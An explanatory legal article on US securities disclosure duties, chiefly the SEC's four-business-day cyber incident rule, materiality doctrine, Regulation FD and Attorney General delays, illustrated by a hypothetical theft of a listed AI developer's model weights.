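# Securities disclosure rules and AI incidents at listed companies

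## What must listed companies tell investors?

Securities disclosure rules require listed companies, whose shares trade on a public exchange, to publish certain facts about their business so that investors can judge what the shares are worth. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, writes and enforces most of these rules. Since 2023, they have required companies to report a serious cyberattack within days. Several large AI developers are listed companies or belong to one (examples include Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta). A theft or accident at such a firm could matter to its shareholders, but a government might want to hear about it first and in private.

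Suppose a listed developer discovers that someone may have stolen one of its most capable models. Its security team has noticed a large transfer of data out of a server that holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Nobody yet knows whether the files left complete, or who took them. The company's chief lawyer lists who might need to know: the board, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), large customers, rival developers who may face the same attacker, the stock exchange and the shareholders. A call to the FBI would be a confidential notification, which is a report to a government body that isn't made public at the time. Telling the shareholders would be public disclosure, because a company with millions of shareholders cannot inform them all without informing everyone else, including whoever took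 the files.

### Scheduled reports and sudden events

A listed US company files an annual report (Form 10-K) and three quarterly reports (Form 10-Q). These contain its accounts, a discussion of known trends and uncertainties that could materially affect its sales or income, and a risk factors section describing what could go wrong. If the developer's next quarterly report is seven weeks away, the reporting schedule alone doesn't require it to tell investors anything until then.

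Form 8-K covers the time in between. A company must file one soon after any of a fixed list of events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. Item 1.05, added in 2023, requires a company to report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The developer could also report voluntarily. SEC staff want companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they have judged material and to report any others under Item 8.01, which is for optional news, according to *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Issues Additional Guidance Relating to Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), a client note from the law firm Cahill.

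Outside these lists, federal law imposes no general duty on companies to publish important news as soon as they have it. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements and misleading omissions in connection with buying or selling securities, but the U.S. Supreme Court wrote in a footnote to *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading" under the rule. Courts have followed the footnote, although it was unnecessary to the decision and the securities-law scholar Langevoort (2025) regards it as a mistake. The Court took the requirement of a prior duty from *Chiarella v. United States*, an insider-trading case, where anonymous trading on an open market raises problems of its own. Langevoort argues that the Court could have treated corporate disclosure as a separate question.

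Stock exchanges ask for more. Nasdaq's rule, which Securities Law Blog's *NASDAQ Issues New FAQ On MarketWatch News Submittals* (2024) quotes, calls for "prompt disclosure to the public" of material information "except in unusual circumstances". The exception is fairly wide. Nasdaq's commentary, in a 2009 filing among the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Proposed Rule Changes*, lets a company hold back news if it can keep the matter confidential and if immediate publication would prejudice its legitimate corporate objectives, though it must still tell Nasdaq on request. The developer could probably rely on this on Monday. It would be on weaker ground once the story began to leak. (European Union law starts from the opposite presumption: a listed company must publish inside information as soon as possible unless it meets the conditions for delay.)

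*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, Reuters, 2026) found no broad US requirement that AI developers publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Whether a listed developer must disclose such an event therefore depends largely on whether it is material.

### When a fact is material

The legal meaning of "material" comes from a takeover dispute. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on TSC's board of ten. In November 1969 the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, sued because the proxy statement (the document that asks shareholders for their votes) left out, among other things, that National's president chaired TSC's board. An appeals court sided with Northway, reasoning that a material fact is any fact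 that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important.

In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this bar was too low. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion defined an omitted fact as material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to treat it as important when choosing how to vote. A plaintiff must show a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information, but need not prove that it would have changed anyone's vote. Marshall worried that under a lower threshold, managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". The proxy statement in the case had already disclosed the 34% stake and the five nominees, so the chairmanship was not so obviously important that a court could rule on it without a trial.

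The "total mix" also matters for the stolen model. Disclosing the theft adds less to what investors know if newspapers have already reported it in detail, and more if the company has told investors for years that its lead depends on keeping its weights secret. The harder problem on Monday is that the theft may not have happened.

The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this kind of uncertainty in *Basic*. Basic Incorporated, a manufacturer of heat-resistant materials, began merger talks with Combustion Engineering in September 1976. In 1977 and 1978 it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court applied the *TSC* standard to Rule 10b-5 and, for events that might not happen, adopted a test that an appeals court had devised twenty years earlier. Under that test, materiality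 depends on balancing "the indicated probability that the event will occur" against its "anticipated magnitude", given the size of the company's whole business.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the balance can shift, although courts do not calculate in this way. The expected loss is the probability that the thief has a complete copy, multiplied by the fall in the company's value that a complete copy would cause. Suppose the developer is worth $500 billion and a confirmed theft would reduce that by a fifth, or $100 billion. If the probability is 2% on Monday, the expected loss is $2 billion, or 0.4% of the company's value. If the server logs show by Wednesday that most of the files were sent outside the company, the probability might be 60% and the expected loss $60 billion, or 12%. No court has set the expected loss at which a theft becomes material, and the Court in *Basic* quoted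 an official advisory committee's view that nobody can turn materiality into a numerical formula.

The Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected companies' requests for a clearer test of what is material. Basic wanted merger talks to count as material only after the parties had agreed on price and structure. The drug manufacturer in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) wanted reports of side effects to count only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer. A developer therefore cannot safely treat a suspected theft as immaterial merely because its investigators have not proved it. The SEC had argued in *Basic* that a possible merger can matter to investors even if no merger follows, and the same reasoning would make some false alarms material until they are found to be false.

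The company's actions may later serve as evidence of how likely it thought the event was. For mergers, the Court pointed to board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations between principals. By analogy, an emergency board meeting on Monday night would suggest that the directors took the theft seriously, and a call to the FBI might suggest the same.

In *Basic*, the company argued that early merger talks need secrecy. The Court did not deny that secrecy might be useful, but held it irrelevant to materiality, since a reasonable investor cares about a fact whether or not publishing it would do harm. Arguments that a disclosure would come too early bear instead on when a company has a duty to speak. On this reasoning, a developer cannot call the theft immaterial because it thinks publicity would help the thief. It needs a rule that permits delay, such as the one that lets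 the US Attorney General postpone an Item 1.05 report on grounds of national security or public safety.

### Silence and half-truths

A company that decides it does not yet know enough to call an incident material may say nothing, but it may not say something misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed the boundary between the two in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024).

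Macquarie owned terminals that stored liquids including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted a 0.5% cap on sulphur in ships' fuel, to take effect in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), arguing that Macquarie had a duty to report the cap as a known uncertainty in its periodic filings. The Supreme Court unanimously held that breaching such a duty is not enough for a claim under the rule. The rule covers half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out a critical qualification, but not "pure omissions", where the missing fact does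 not make anything the company said misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, quoted by SCOTUSblog, likened a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert.

Much now depends on what the developer has already said and what it says next. If a reporter calls on Wednesday, "no comment" is generally the legal equivalent of silence. "We have no indication that anyone has accessed our models" would be false, or close enough to invite a lawsuit. Risk factors can also mislead investors, though less obviously. A warning that attackers *could* steal the company's models is harmless in an ordinary quarter, but if the company repeats it after learning that attackers probably have, readers will assume that no theft has happened yet.

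*Macquarie* makes silence safer only from private lawsuits. The SEC can still punish a company for failing to file a report that its rules require. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document a company files to sell securities to the public. A developer in the middle of a share offering that week therefore has much less room to keep quiet. Directors who know about the theft cannot sell their own shares before it becomes public, because that would be insider trading.

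### Telling a government in private

The company may also hesitate to call the FBI because of Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which forbids a listed company to give important news to favoured outsiders before the public has it. A lawyer in a hurry might wrongly think this rules out telling the FBI. The rule was aimed at a narrower practice, common in the 1990s, in which many companies gave advance warning of their earnings to securities analysts and selected institutional investors, who could then trade before anyone else knew.

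The SEC's first draft of the regulation covered disclosures to "any person" outside the company. Commenters objected that this would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and regulators, so the final version, in the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), applies only to named categories of recipient. In the current text, eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, these are still brokers and dealers, investment advisers and institutional managers, investment companies and hedge funds, and holders of the company's securities who might foreseeably trade on the news. If a senior official knowingly gives material non-public information to any of these recipients, the company must publish it simultaneously. If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish the information within 24 hours of a senior official realising what happened or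 by the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever is later.

Government agencies are not on the list, and the SEC wrote in 2000 that the rule should not interfere with communications to them. It also considered officials who own the company's shares. A company would not ordinarily expect such officials to trade on what they learn at work, and any who did would probably face liability for insider trading. A public body that invests in the developer, such as a state pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund, is a harder case because it is itself a shareholder. In that case, the company could rely on an exclusion for recipients who expressly agree, even orally, to keep the information confidential.

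Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC division that oversees company filings, applied these rules to cyberattacks in June 2024 in *Selective Disclosure of Information Regarding Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024). He wrote that companies may tell the FBI, CISA and other agencies about an incident at any point, including before they have assessed its materiality, and encouraged them to do so "at the earliest possible moment". His staff statement has no legal force of its own, but it quotes the SEC's 2023 release on the cyber rule, which carries the Commission's authority. Under that release, a company may alert government before it decides on materiality, provided that it does not unreasonably delay the decision, and sharing information "does not in itself necessarily constitute a determination of materiality". The developer can therefore call the FBI on Monday afternoon without publishing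 anything that day.

### Two questions and four interests

The law thus keeps the public duty and the private warning formally separate, but in practice each may affect the other. The public duty might reveal an AI emergency before the governments concerned had agreed on what to do. It might also deter companies from giving private warnings at all. The obstacle would be the dated record a warning leaves of what the company knew and how worried it was, not Regulation FD. The words "in itself necessarily" leave room for a plaintiff, or the SEC, to use that record as part of a larger case.

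Investors have the clearest interest in early publication. Anyone who buys the developer's shares on Tuesday pays a price that does not reflect the theft, and the seller may be lucky or may know more than the buyer. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that investors already lack useful information about how AI contributes to corporate performance and risk. A government may want to delay publication for a few days so that it can trace the weights and speak to allies before the thief learns that anyone has noticed.

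The people a stolen model could hurt do not all want the same thing from disclosure. A hospital that might face attacks built with the model would want a warning quickly, and a public filing may be the only one it gets, but the hospital would also suffer if the filing prompted the thief to act sooner. Materiality depends only on what a reasonable investor would consider important, so danger to outsiders counts only so far as it could cost the company money through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

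The company wants help from the authorities and no panic among its shareholders. It also wants to avoid lawsuits from investors who bought before it disclosed anything, and from investors who sold in alarm at a theft that turned out not to have happened. Its managers have to decide with the facts they have on Monday, but a judge or jury will judge that decision years later, knowing what happened afterward.

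## How does the SEC's four-business-day rule work?

Before 2023, no SEC rule set a deadline for companies to inform investors of a cyberattack. Guidance from 2011 and 2018 explained how the general disclosure duties applied, but SEC staff found that companies' filings had left out some attacks the press had reported. In March 2022 the Commission proposed a fixed deadline. It received more than 150 comment letters, many from companies and trade associations that feared that disclosure would help attackers, and in July 2023 the SEC (2023) adopted a narrower version. Most companies have had to comply since 18 December 2023, and smaller ones since June 2024.

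The rule was still in force in mid-June 2026, when eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, the government's online text of the regulation that defines the rule's terms, showed no amendment since 2023. Banking associations have asked the SEC to rescind the disclosure requirement.

### From discovery to deadline

Most items on Form 8-K give a company four business days from the event itself, such as the departure of an auditor. Item 1.05, which covers cybersecurity incidents, gives it four business days from the day it determines that the incident is material. The SEC chose this starting point because a company will rarely know whether an intrusion is material on the day it discovers it. Shortly before the rule took effect, *Cybersecurity Disclosure* (Gerding, 2023) pointed out that the deadline does not depend on when the attack happened or when the company discovered it.

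The four business days start when a company decides that an incident is material, so a company may be tempted to put off deciding. The SEC's draft told companies to decide "as soon as reasonably practicable after discovery of the incident". Some commenters objected that this would push companies to decide before they knew enough, and others that nobody could tell whether a company had complied. The final instruction requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident".

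The release gives examples of unreasonable delay. If a board committee decides on materiality, the company cannot delay the committee's meeting past the time it normally takes to convene the members. It also cannot extend its deadlines for assessing severity, or change its criteria for telling senior managers, to support a delayed decision. A company that follows its normal practices and disclosure controls has done enough to show good faith.

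A company cannot put off deciding whether an incident is material just because its investigation is unfinished. The SEC thinks a company may know enough to call an incident material, even while much about it remains unclear, if the attack reaches what the company considers its "crown jewels" or someone takes large quantities of particularly important data. The weights of a developer's best model would presumably qualify. If the developer in the earlier example knows by Wednesday that someone has taken most of the files, it cannot delay the decision until it finds out who took them.

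Suppose the company's disclosure committee decides on Friday, four days after the security team noticed the transfer, that the theft is material. The count starts on Monday, the next business day, so the company must file by Thursday, ten days after the discovery. A decision on Saturday or Sunday would lead to the same deadline. If that Monday were a federal holiday, the deadline would move to Friday. If the committee had instead made its decision on the afternoon of the discovery, the company would have had to file by the Friday of that first week. The rule sets no maximum time between discovering an incident and deciding that it is material, so one company might report within four days and another after several weeks without either necessarily breaking the rule.

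Commenters asked for more time, suggesting five business days, 15 business days or 30 days, or a period that would begin only once the company had contained the attack. The security firm Rapid7 wrote that in its experience companies could contain and mitigate the vast majority of incidents within 30 days. The SEC rejected all of these proposals. It reasoned that investors would be trading at the wrong price in the meantime, and that anyone who knew of the attack, including the attackers, could profit by trading before the news came out.

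The SEC accepted that the existence of a filing might tip off an attacker, but decided that investors' need for timely information justified the remaining risk. That reasoning is fairly good in ransomware cases, where the attackers usually announce themselves because they want to be paid. It is weaker for a quiet theft, since the most useful thing a thief could learn from the filing is that the company has noticed. For such cases, the rule relies mainly on the Attorney General's power to postpone disclosure.

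### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

None of this applies unless the event is a "cybersecurity incident". Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on the content of company reports, defines the term in one sentence. The table sets out that sentence phrase by phrase, with the SEC's explanation of each part. (A "registrant" is a company that reports to the SEC.)

| Words of the definition | How the SEC explains them |
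|---|---|
| "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences" | An accident can qualify, such as exposing customer data by mistake. Small attacks count together if they are related, for instance because one attacker is behind them or several attackers exploit the same weakness. |
| "on or conducted through a registrant's information systems" | The systems are electronic resources that the company owns or uses. A rented cloud server counts and a paper file does not. |
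| "that jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" | Danger is enough. The company need not have suffered harm yet. |
| "of a registrant's information systems or any information residing therein" | Any kind of information qualifies, but the company has to file only if the incident's effect on it is material. |

Many commenters wanted to replace "jeopardizes" with a phrase that required actual harm. The SEC kept the word and gave an example similar to the case of the stolen model. A company whose intellectual property has been stolen may lose nothing at first, but it can foresee losses as the thief sells the property to others, so it can determine that the theft is material before those losses occur.

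The words "or used" in the definition of information systems also matter to AI developers, which often train and run models on another company's computers. Many commenters asked the SEC to exclude systems that a company does not control. The SEC refused, because a company could then escape the rule by contracting out all of its information technology. If someone steals weights from a cloud provider's server, the developer and the provider must each assess whether the theft is material to their own investors, so both, one or neither may have to file. The developer does not generally have to make special enquiries of the provider beyond their regular channels of communication, so it could have to decide with limited information.

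The definition does not mention AI. It fits an outsider's theft of model weights, but the word "unauthorized" is harder to apply to something a company's own model did.

### What the filing must say

The company must describe "the material aspects of the nature, scope, and timing of the incident". It must also describe the incident's material impact, or reasonably likely material impact, on the company, including its finances. The SEC says that, besides money already lost, impact can include harm to the company's reputation, customer or supplier relationships and competitiveness, as well as possible lawsuits or investigations by US or foreign authorities. It declined to set a threshold in dollars or as a percentage of revenue because an incident might seriously damage a company's reputation without crossing one.

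The 2022 proposal would also have required a company to say when it discovered the incident, whether the incident was continuing, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had repaired the damage. Commenters called this a road map for attackers, and the SEC dropped all four as fixed requirements. It also added an instruction that lets a company leave out technical specifics about its planned response, security systems, networks and devices, or possible weak points if publishing them would make it harder to deal with the incident.

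The developer's filing could therefore leave out which server the thief used, how the thief got in, and what the investigators can see. But the SEC notes that some incidents will still call for a discussion of stolen data or lost intellectual property, and if the loss of the weights makes the incident material, the developer could hardly describe the incident's nature without mentioning the theft. A filing of three or four sentences might satisfy the rule and still tell the thief, rival developers and foreign governments that a model has been stolen.

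If the company does not yet know something the form requires, it says so in the filing, then files an amendment within four business days after the information becomes available or after the company works it out "without unreasonable delay". This duty covers only gaps in the original report, so the company need not publish every new finding. It may still have to correct a statement that was wrong when it was made, or update one on which investors still rely. Suppose the first filing says that the number of files taken is unknown and that the thief did not reach any customer data. The company would have to amend the filing once it established the number. If it found evidence that the thief had reached customer data, it would probably have to correct its statement under the older rules against misleading investors.

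The company must also add machine-readable tags to the filing so that software can find it and compare it with others. Traders and journalists who monitor the SEC's database are therefore likely to notice it quickly.

### Late filings and foreign companies

A company that misses the deadline has two protections. Failing to file an Item 1.05 report does not by itself count as fraud under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act or Rule 10b-5. The SEC has given the same protection to several other Form 8-K items that require managers to judge materiality quickly. A company that files late also keeps its right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities.

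Neither protection covers a false or misleading filing, and the SEC can still act against a late one. Several commenters asked the SEC to let companies "furnish" the report instead of "filing" it, which would have removed liability under Section 18 of the Exchange Act for misleading statements in filed documents. The SEC refused, saying that this liability would help keep the reports accurate. In private litigation, a late report is therefore generally safer than a wrong one, and a cautious lawyer may prefer to delay filing until they are sure the wording is accurate.

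Item 1.05's four-business-day deadline often does not apply to foreign companies with US listings, because it does not cover "foreign private issuers". A foreign private issuer is, roughly, a foreign company that either is not mostly owned by US residents or lacks other strong ties to the United States, such as having most of its executives or assets there. It files Form 6-K instead of Form 8-K, to pass on information about a material cybersecurity incident that it has disclosed or publicised abroad, or given to a stock exchange or its shareholders. A European or Asian developer listed in New York that qualifies would publish on a timetable set largely by its home market. Canadian companies that qualify for a special arrangement between Canada and the United States may use Canadian disclosure standards.

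### Incidents that may not be material

Some companies will want to disclose an incident before they have decided whether it is material. Item 1.05 does not expressly forbid them to use it for such disclosures, and some of the first companies to file did so. The staff has preferred Item 8.01 in these cases since May 2024, when Gerding (2024) argued in *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* that investors would otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones, and serious ones for minor ones.

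A company that reports an incident under Item 8.01 must still decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material. If it decides that it is, it has four business days to file again under Item 1.05. Gerding also described incidents so significant that a company can call them material before it has worked out their effects. The company should then file under Item 1.05, say that it does not yet know the impact, and amend the report later.

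The developer could therefore disclose early, reporting on Tuesday under Item 8.01 that it is investigating unauthorised access to its systems and has not decided whether the incident is material. This would reduce the risk of misleading investors by silence, but it would also alert the thief nine days before the Thursday deadline. The company would also gain little if the thief then deleted the files or the investigation came to nothing. NYU's *SEC Releases New Guidance on Material Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure* summarises staff guidance that a company must still assess materiality after an attack has ended, or appears to have ended. The staff wrote this with ransom payments in mind, but it would apply equally to a thief who promised to return the weights.

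After filing, a company can still give more detail about an incident privately to suppliers, customers and other firms that face the same attacker, provided that it complies with Regulation FD. Gerding said so in his June 2024 statement on selective disclosure, rejecting some companies' belief that they could discuss only what they had filed. The developer could therefore tell a rival lab which weakness the thief had used without disclosing it in a public report.

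A company does not concede that an incident is material merely by asking the Justice Department about a delay or calling the FBI, according to a staff interpretation that Gerding quoted in December 2023. Contacting them does not start a fixed timetable either. It may still change the company's own assessment, for example, if the FBI knows that the same group has already sold data from three other victims. Gerding acknowledged that talking to agencies may help a company understand how severe an incident is. He added that the agencies may weigh matters other than the interests of a reasonable investor, so an official's alarm does not settle whether the incident is material.

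### What companies have filed and how markets reacted

Companies have filed few reports under the rule. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) collected all the Item 1.05 filings in the SEC's database up to 12 November 2025 and found 54, from 36 companies. The SEC had estimated that about 7,300 companies file on domestic forms, so roughly one in 200 had used the item in nearly two years. This may be because most attacks are immaterial. One commenter on the draft rule cited a 2022 study that put material breaches at less than 1% of the total. The low number of filings could also mean that companies are slow to call incidents material, and a count of filings cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

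The SEC staff's advice on Item 8.01 seems to have changed where companies report incidents. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, a 2025 review by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, found that of 41 companies that disclosed a new incident on Form 8-K after April 2024, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05. Investors therefore learn of many incidents that the company has not found material or has not yet assessed.

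*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, concludes that companies disclose breaches far more quickly than they did before the rule took effect. Companies file Form 8-K sooner after discovering a breach than they use other disclosure channels, and they have become more likely to file one since the rule took effect. The improvement appears to come largely from companies switching to Form 8-K.

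Filing quickly has made the disclosures less informative. After 11 companies had reported under the new item, Debevoise & Plimpton (2024), a law firm that advises on such filings, observed that companies were disclosing before they had analysed the financial effects. This is at odds with part of the SEC's case for the four-day limit, which was that a company would already have worked out most of the financial impact while deciding whether the incident was material. SEC staff then wrote to several of the companies about their filings (Debevoise & Plimpton, 2025).

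In later filings, companies have said more about which systems and data the attackers reached, but Greenberg Traurig found the amendments less useful. They mostly confirmed that operations had resumed without material impact, and many did not make clear when the company had learned the new information. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a company met its second four-business-day deadline.

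Block also measured how share prices changed from the close on the trading day before each filing to the close five trading days after it. Prices fell by an average of 3.07%, but the changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.36 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval calculated from those figures runs from a fall of about 5.6% to a fall of about 0.5%. Technology companies did no worse than others.

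Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49% on average, while those in larger companies rose by 0.43%. A listed AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would be in the second group.

These averages need caution. Block used raw price changes and did not subtract movements in the wider market, so a bad week for all shares would look like a reaction to a breach. He also treated each filing as a separate event, although 15 of the 36 companies filed more than once. The rule requires amended reports, so some of the repeat filings are probably updates on a single attack, which would make the true uncertainty greater than calculated. If the news had leaked before the window opened, the study would miss the first fall. The incidents in the sample are also a poor guide to the loss of a company's most valuable model, because a theft of customer records rarely threatens a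 large company's main source of income, whereas a theft of model weights might.

### How the SEC has enforced cyber disclosure

Gerding wrote in 2023 that his SEC division did not seek to "penalize foot faults" and might send companies comments to guide their future filings. The agency's best-known enforcement cases on cyber disclosure in this period concern misleading statements about attacks that predate Item 1.05.

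In October 2024 the SEC announced settlements with four technology companies over their disclosures about the SolarWinds attack. In that attack, which the US government attributed to Russian intelligence, hackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software to get into its customers' systems. Unisys agreed to pay $4 million, and Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast about $1 million each, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, Unisys had described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken gigabytes of data. The SEC also said that Avaya had told investors the attackers reached a limited number of email messages, without mentioning that they had also reached at least 145 files in its cloud storage, and that Mimecast had not described the nature of the code the attackers took.

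The Unisys case shows that a warning about what attackers "could" do is harmless in an ordinary quarter but can cost a company money after a theft. The Mimecast case is perhaps closer to that of the stolen model, because Mimecast had disclosed a theft and the dispute was about how much it had said. Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from the settlements. They argued that the missing details were not material and that such cases would encourage companies to fill their reports with trivia.

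The SEC's case against SolarWinds itself failed. The agency sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing them of overstating the company's security and playing down the attack. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the claims, including those about the Form 8-K that SolarWinds filed soon after it learned of the attack. The judge found that those claims relied on hindsight. He allowed a claim that a statement on the company's website had misrepresented its security practices, but the SEC dropped it in November 2025 and cannot bring the case again.

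The judge's view of the early Form 8-K should reassure a company that has to describe an attack within days, before it has all the facts. But none of these cases applied the words "without unreasonable delay", so they don't establish how long a developer may take to decide whether an incident is material.

The first accusation that a company had missed the new deadline came from the ransomware gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. In November 2023 the gang said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, which sells software to lenders. When the company did not pay, the gang submitted a complaint through the SEC's website, alleging that MeridianLink had failed to report the breach under Item 1.05 within four business days, and published a screenshot of it. The complaint was wrong on the law because companies did not have to comply until 18 December. Even if the rule had applied, the four days would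 have started only when MeridianLink itself determined that the incident was material. MeridianLink said that it had found no evidence of access to its production systems and that the incident had caused little interruption.

The gang had still found a way to use the rule as a threat. An attacker knows about a theft before the victim does, can tell the SEC or a newspaper at any time, and has no duty to wait if the government wants the theft kept quiet.

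## When can the US government delay a disclosure?

Under paragraph (c) of Item 1.05 of the cyber rule, a company may delay its report of a material incident if the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice, determines that publishing it "poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety" and notifies the SEC in writing. The SEC had asked only about a delay for national security in its 2022 proposal, and added public safety in response to comments.

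A national-security delay allows a company to postpone disclosure but does not require it to. *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (Department of Justice, 2023) tells an agency that wants a delay to consider whether the company would agree to one. Item 1.05(c) does not let the Attorney General stop a developer that wants to disclose immediately, perhaps because the story is already leaking.

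### Which situations qualify

The department asks whether publishing the report would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself is. The theft of a model that can help design a pathogen might seriously threaten public safety, but that alone would not justify a delay. Someone would have to explain how three or four sentences in a public filing would add to the danger. The department expects such cases to be uncommon, because companies can usually describe an incident in general terms and prompt disclosure often helps the public as well as investors.

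The guidelines describe three situations in which a company could recognise the danger itself:

- The attackers probably used a technique that has no well-known remedy, such as a software flaw without a patch, and the report could lead to more attacks.
- The attack mainly affected a system that holds information the government considers sensitive, and the report would expose the system or the information to further exploitation.
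- The company is repairing critical infrastructure or a critical system, and the attackers could undermine the repair if they learned that the company knew about them.

In other cases, a government agency is likely to see the danger of disclosure before the company does. The report might reveal a confidential source, or information that matters to national security or law enforcement. The government might be about to arrest the attackers or seize their servers. It might also know of repairs to critical systems that the company has not heard about.

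A stolen AI model fits the company's list awkwardly. The item on unpatched flaws would apply only if the thief had used one. The government might well consider the weights sensitive, particularly if the developer had done the research under a government contract, but it is harder to argue that a filing would expose them further once they have been stolen. The department does not define "critical system", and tracing stolen files may not count as a repair. The best argument for a delay would probably be that the FBI had found the server holding the weights and planned to seize it soon. The developer might not know about the plan unless it had been talking to the FBI.

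Neither list mentions giving several governments time to agree on a response. The Attorney General could still grant a delay for this, since the department has sole discretion and presents the lists as what it expects to see. But the request would have to show that publication itself would create a substantial risk while the governments talked.

### Asking before the deadline

A company sends its request to the FBI, either directly or through another agency such as CISA or the Secret Service. The company briefly explains why it thinks disclosure would be dangerous and which of the listed situations applies. The FBI checks its records, consults other agencies and refers the request to the Department of Justice with an assessment. The Attorney General or an authorised official then decides and writes to the SEC. An agency that wants a delay for its own reasons also goes through the FBI.

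All of this has to happen before the report is due. In the earlier example, the developer decides on Friday that the theft is material and must file by the following Thursday. If it first calls the FBI on Friday evening, the government has four working days to investigate, consult, decide and write the letter. If it calls on the Monday when it notices the transfer, the government has nine working days. The department therefore asks companies to make contact well before they finish assessing materiality.

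The FBI published its own instructions for requesting a delay on 6 December 2023, according to *FBI Offers Pathway to Request Delay of SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2023), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The ABA Banking Journal, a trade publication for American banks, reported that the FBI will not process a request unless the company makes it at the same time as it determines that the incident is material. A developer that made that decision on Friday and sent its request on Monday could therefore lose its chance of a delay. The FBI also asks for details such as the state of any repairs, the street address where the incident occurred, and the grounds and length of any earlier delay, according to Crowell & Moring. A company whose model weights were on a rented server may need time to find the address.

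Asking for a delay does not extend the filing deadline, according to interpretations that SEC staff issued in December 2023. Jenkins (2023) reprinted them in *Cybersecurity*, a post on a blog for corporate lawyers. The company must file on time if the Attorney General refuses or has not answered by the deadline. It must also file on time if the Attorney General agrees to a delay before the deadline but does not send the letter to the SEC until afterwards.

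The staff's reading protects investors from a long wait while a request goes unanswered. It also means that the government loses its chance to delay a disclosure if officials don't act in time, in the sort of week when they are busiest. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth had doubted that the process would work at this speed. State laws on data breaches also let police ask for a delay, and the firm told the SEC that in its experience agencies seldom, if ever, put such requests in writing. Another law firm, Wiley, wrote in *SEC Cyber Reporting Mandates* that the delay "appears unlikely to provide meaningful relief to many victims".

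A company that has not yet determined that the incident is material has no disclosure deadline to postpone. Delaying that decision because an FBI agent has informally asked for more time would be risky. The company must still decide without unreasonable delay, and an informal request is not the written determination that Item 1.05(c) requires.

### How long a delay can last

The Attorney General sets the length of each delay, up to the limits in the table. The first delay runs from the date the report was due, not from the date of the attack.

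| Period | Longest delay | What the rule requires | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 days | The Attorney General finds that disclosure poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety | 30 days |
| Additional | 30 days | The Attorney General finds that the risk continues | 60 days |
| Final additional | 60 days | Extraordinary circumstances, and a continuing risk to national security | 120 days |
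| Beyond that | No fixed limit | The Attorney General indicates that more time is necessary, and the SEC grants an exemption by order | Set by the SEC |

The government can delay a disclosure for at most 60 days because of a danger to public safety, unless the danger also threatens national security. One passage of the Department of Justice's guidelines blurs this limit by mentioning public safety in connection with the final delay period too. The SEC's rule would prevail, because the guidelines state that they do not have the force of law.

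After 120 days the decision passes to the SEC, which must apply the ordinary legal test for exempting a company from its rules. Section 36 of the Securities Exchange Act requires an exemption to be necessary or appropriate in the public interest and consistent with the protection of investors. The developer's report was due ten days after it noticed the theft, so the first three periods would run out 130 days after the discovery.

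A company that wants an additional 30 days should ask at least five business days before the first period ends. If the Attorney General refuses or does not reply, the company has four business days from the end of the current delay to file. It also has four business days if the Attorney General ends a delay early, for example because the police have made arrests. The guidelines invite an agency that disagrees with a refusal to send more material, but they offer the company no similar option and no appeal.

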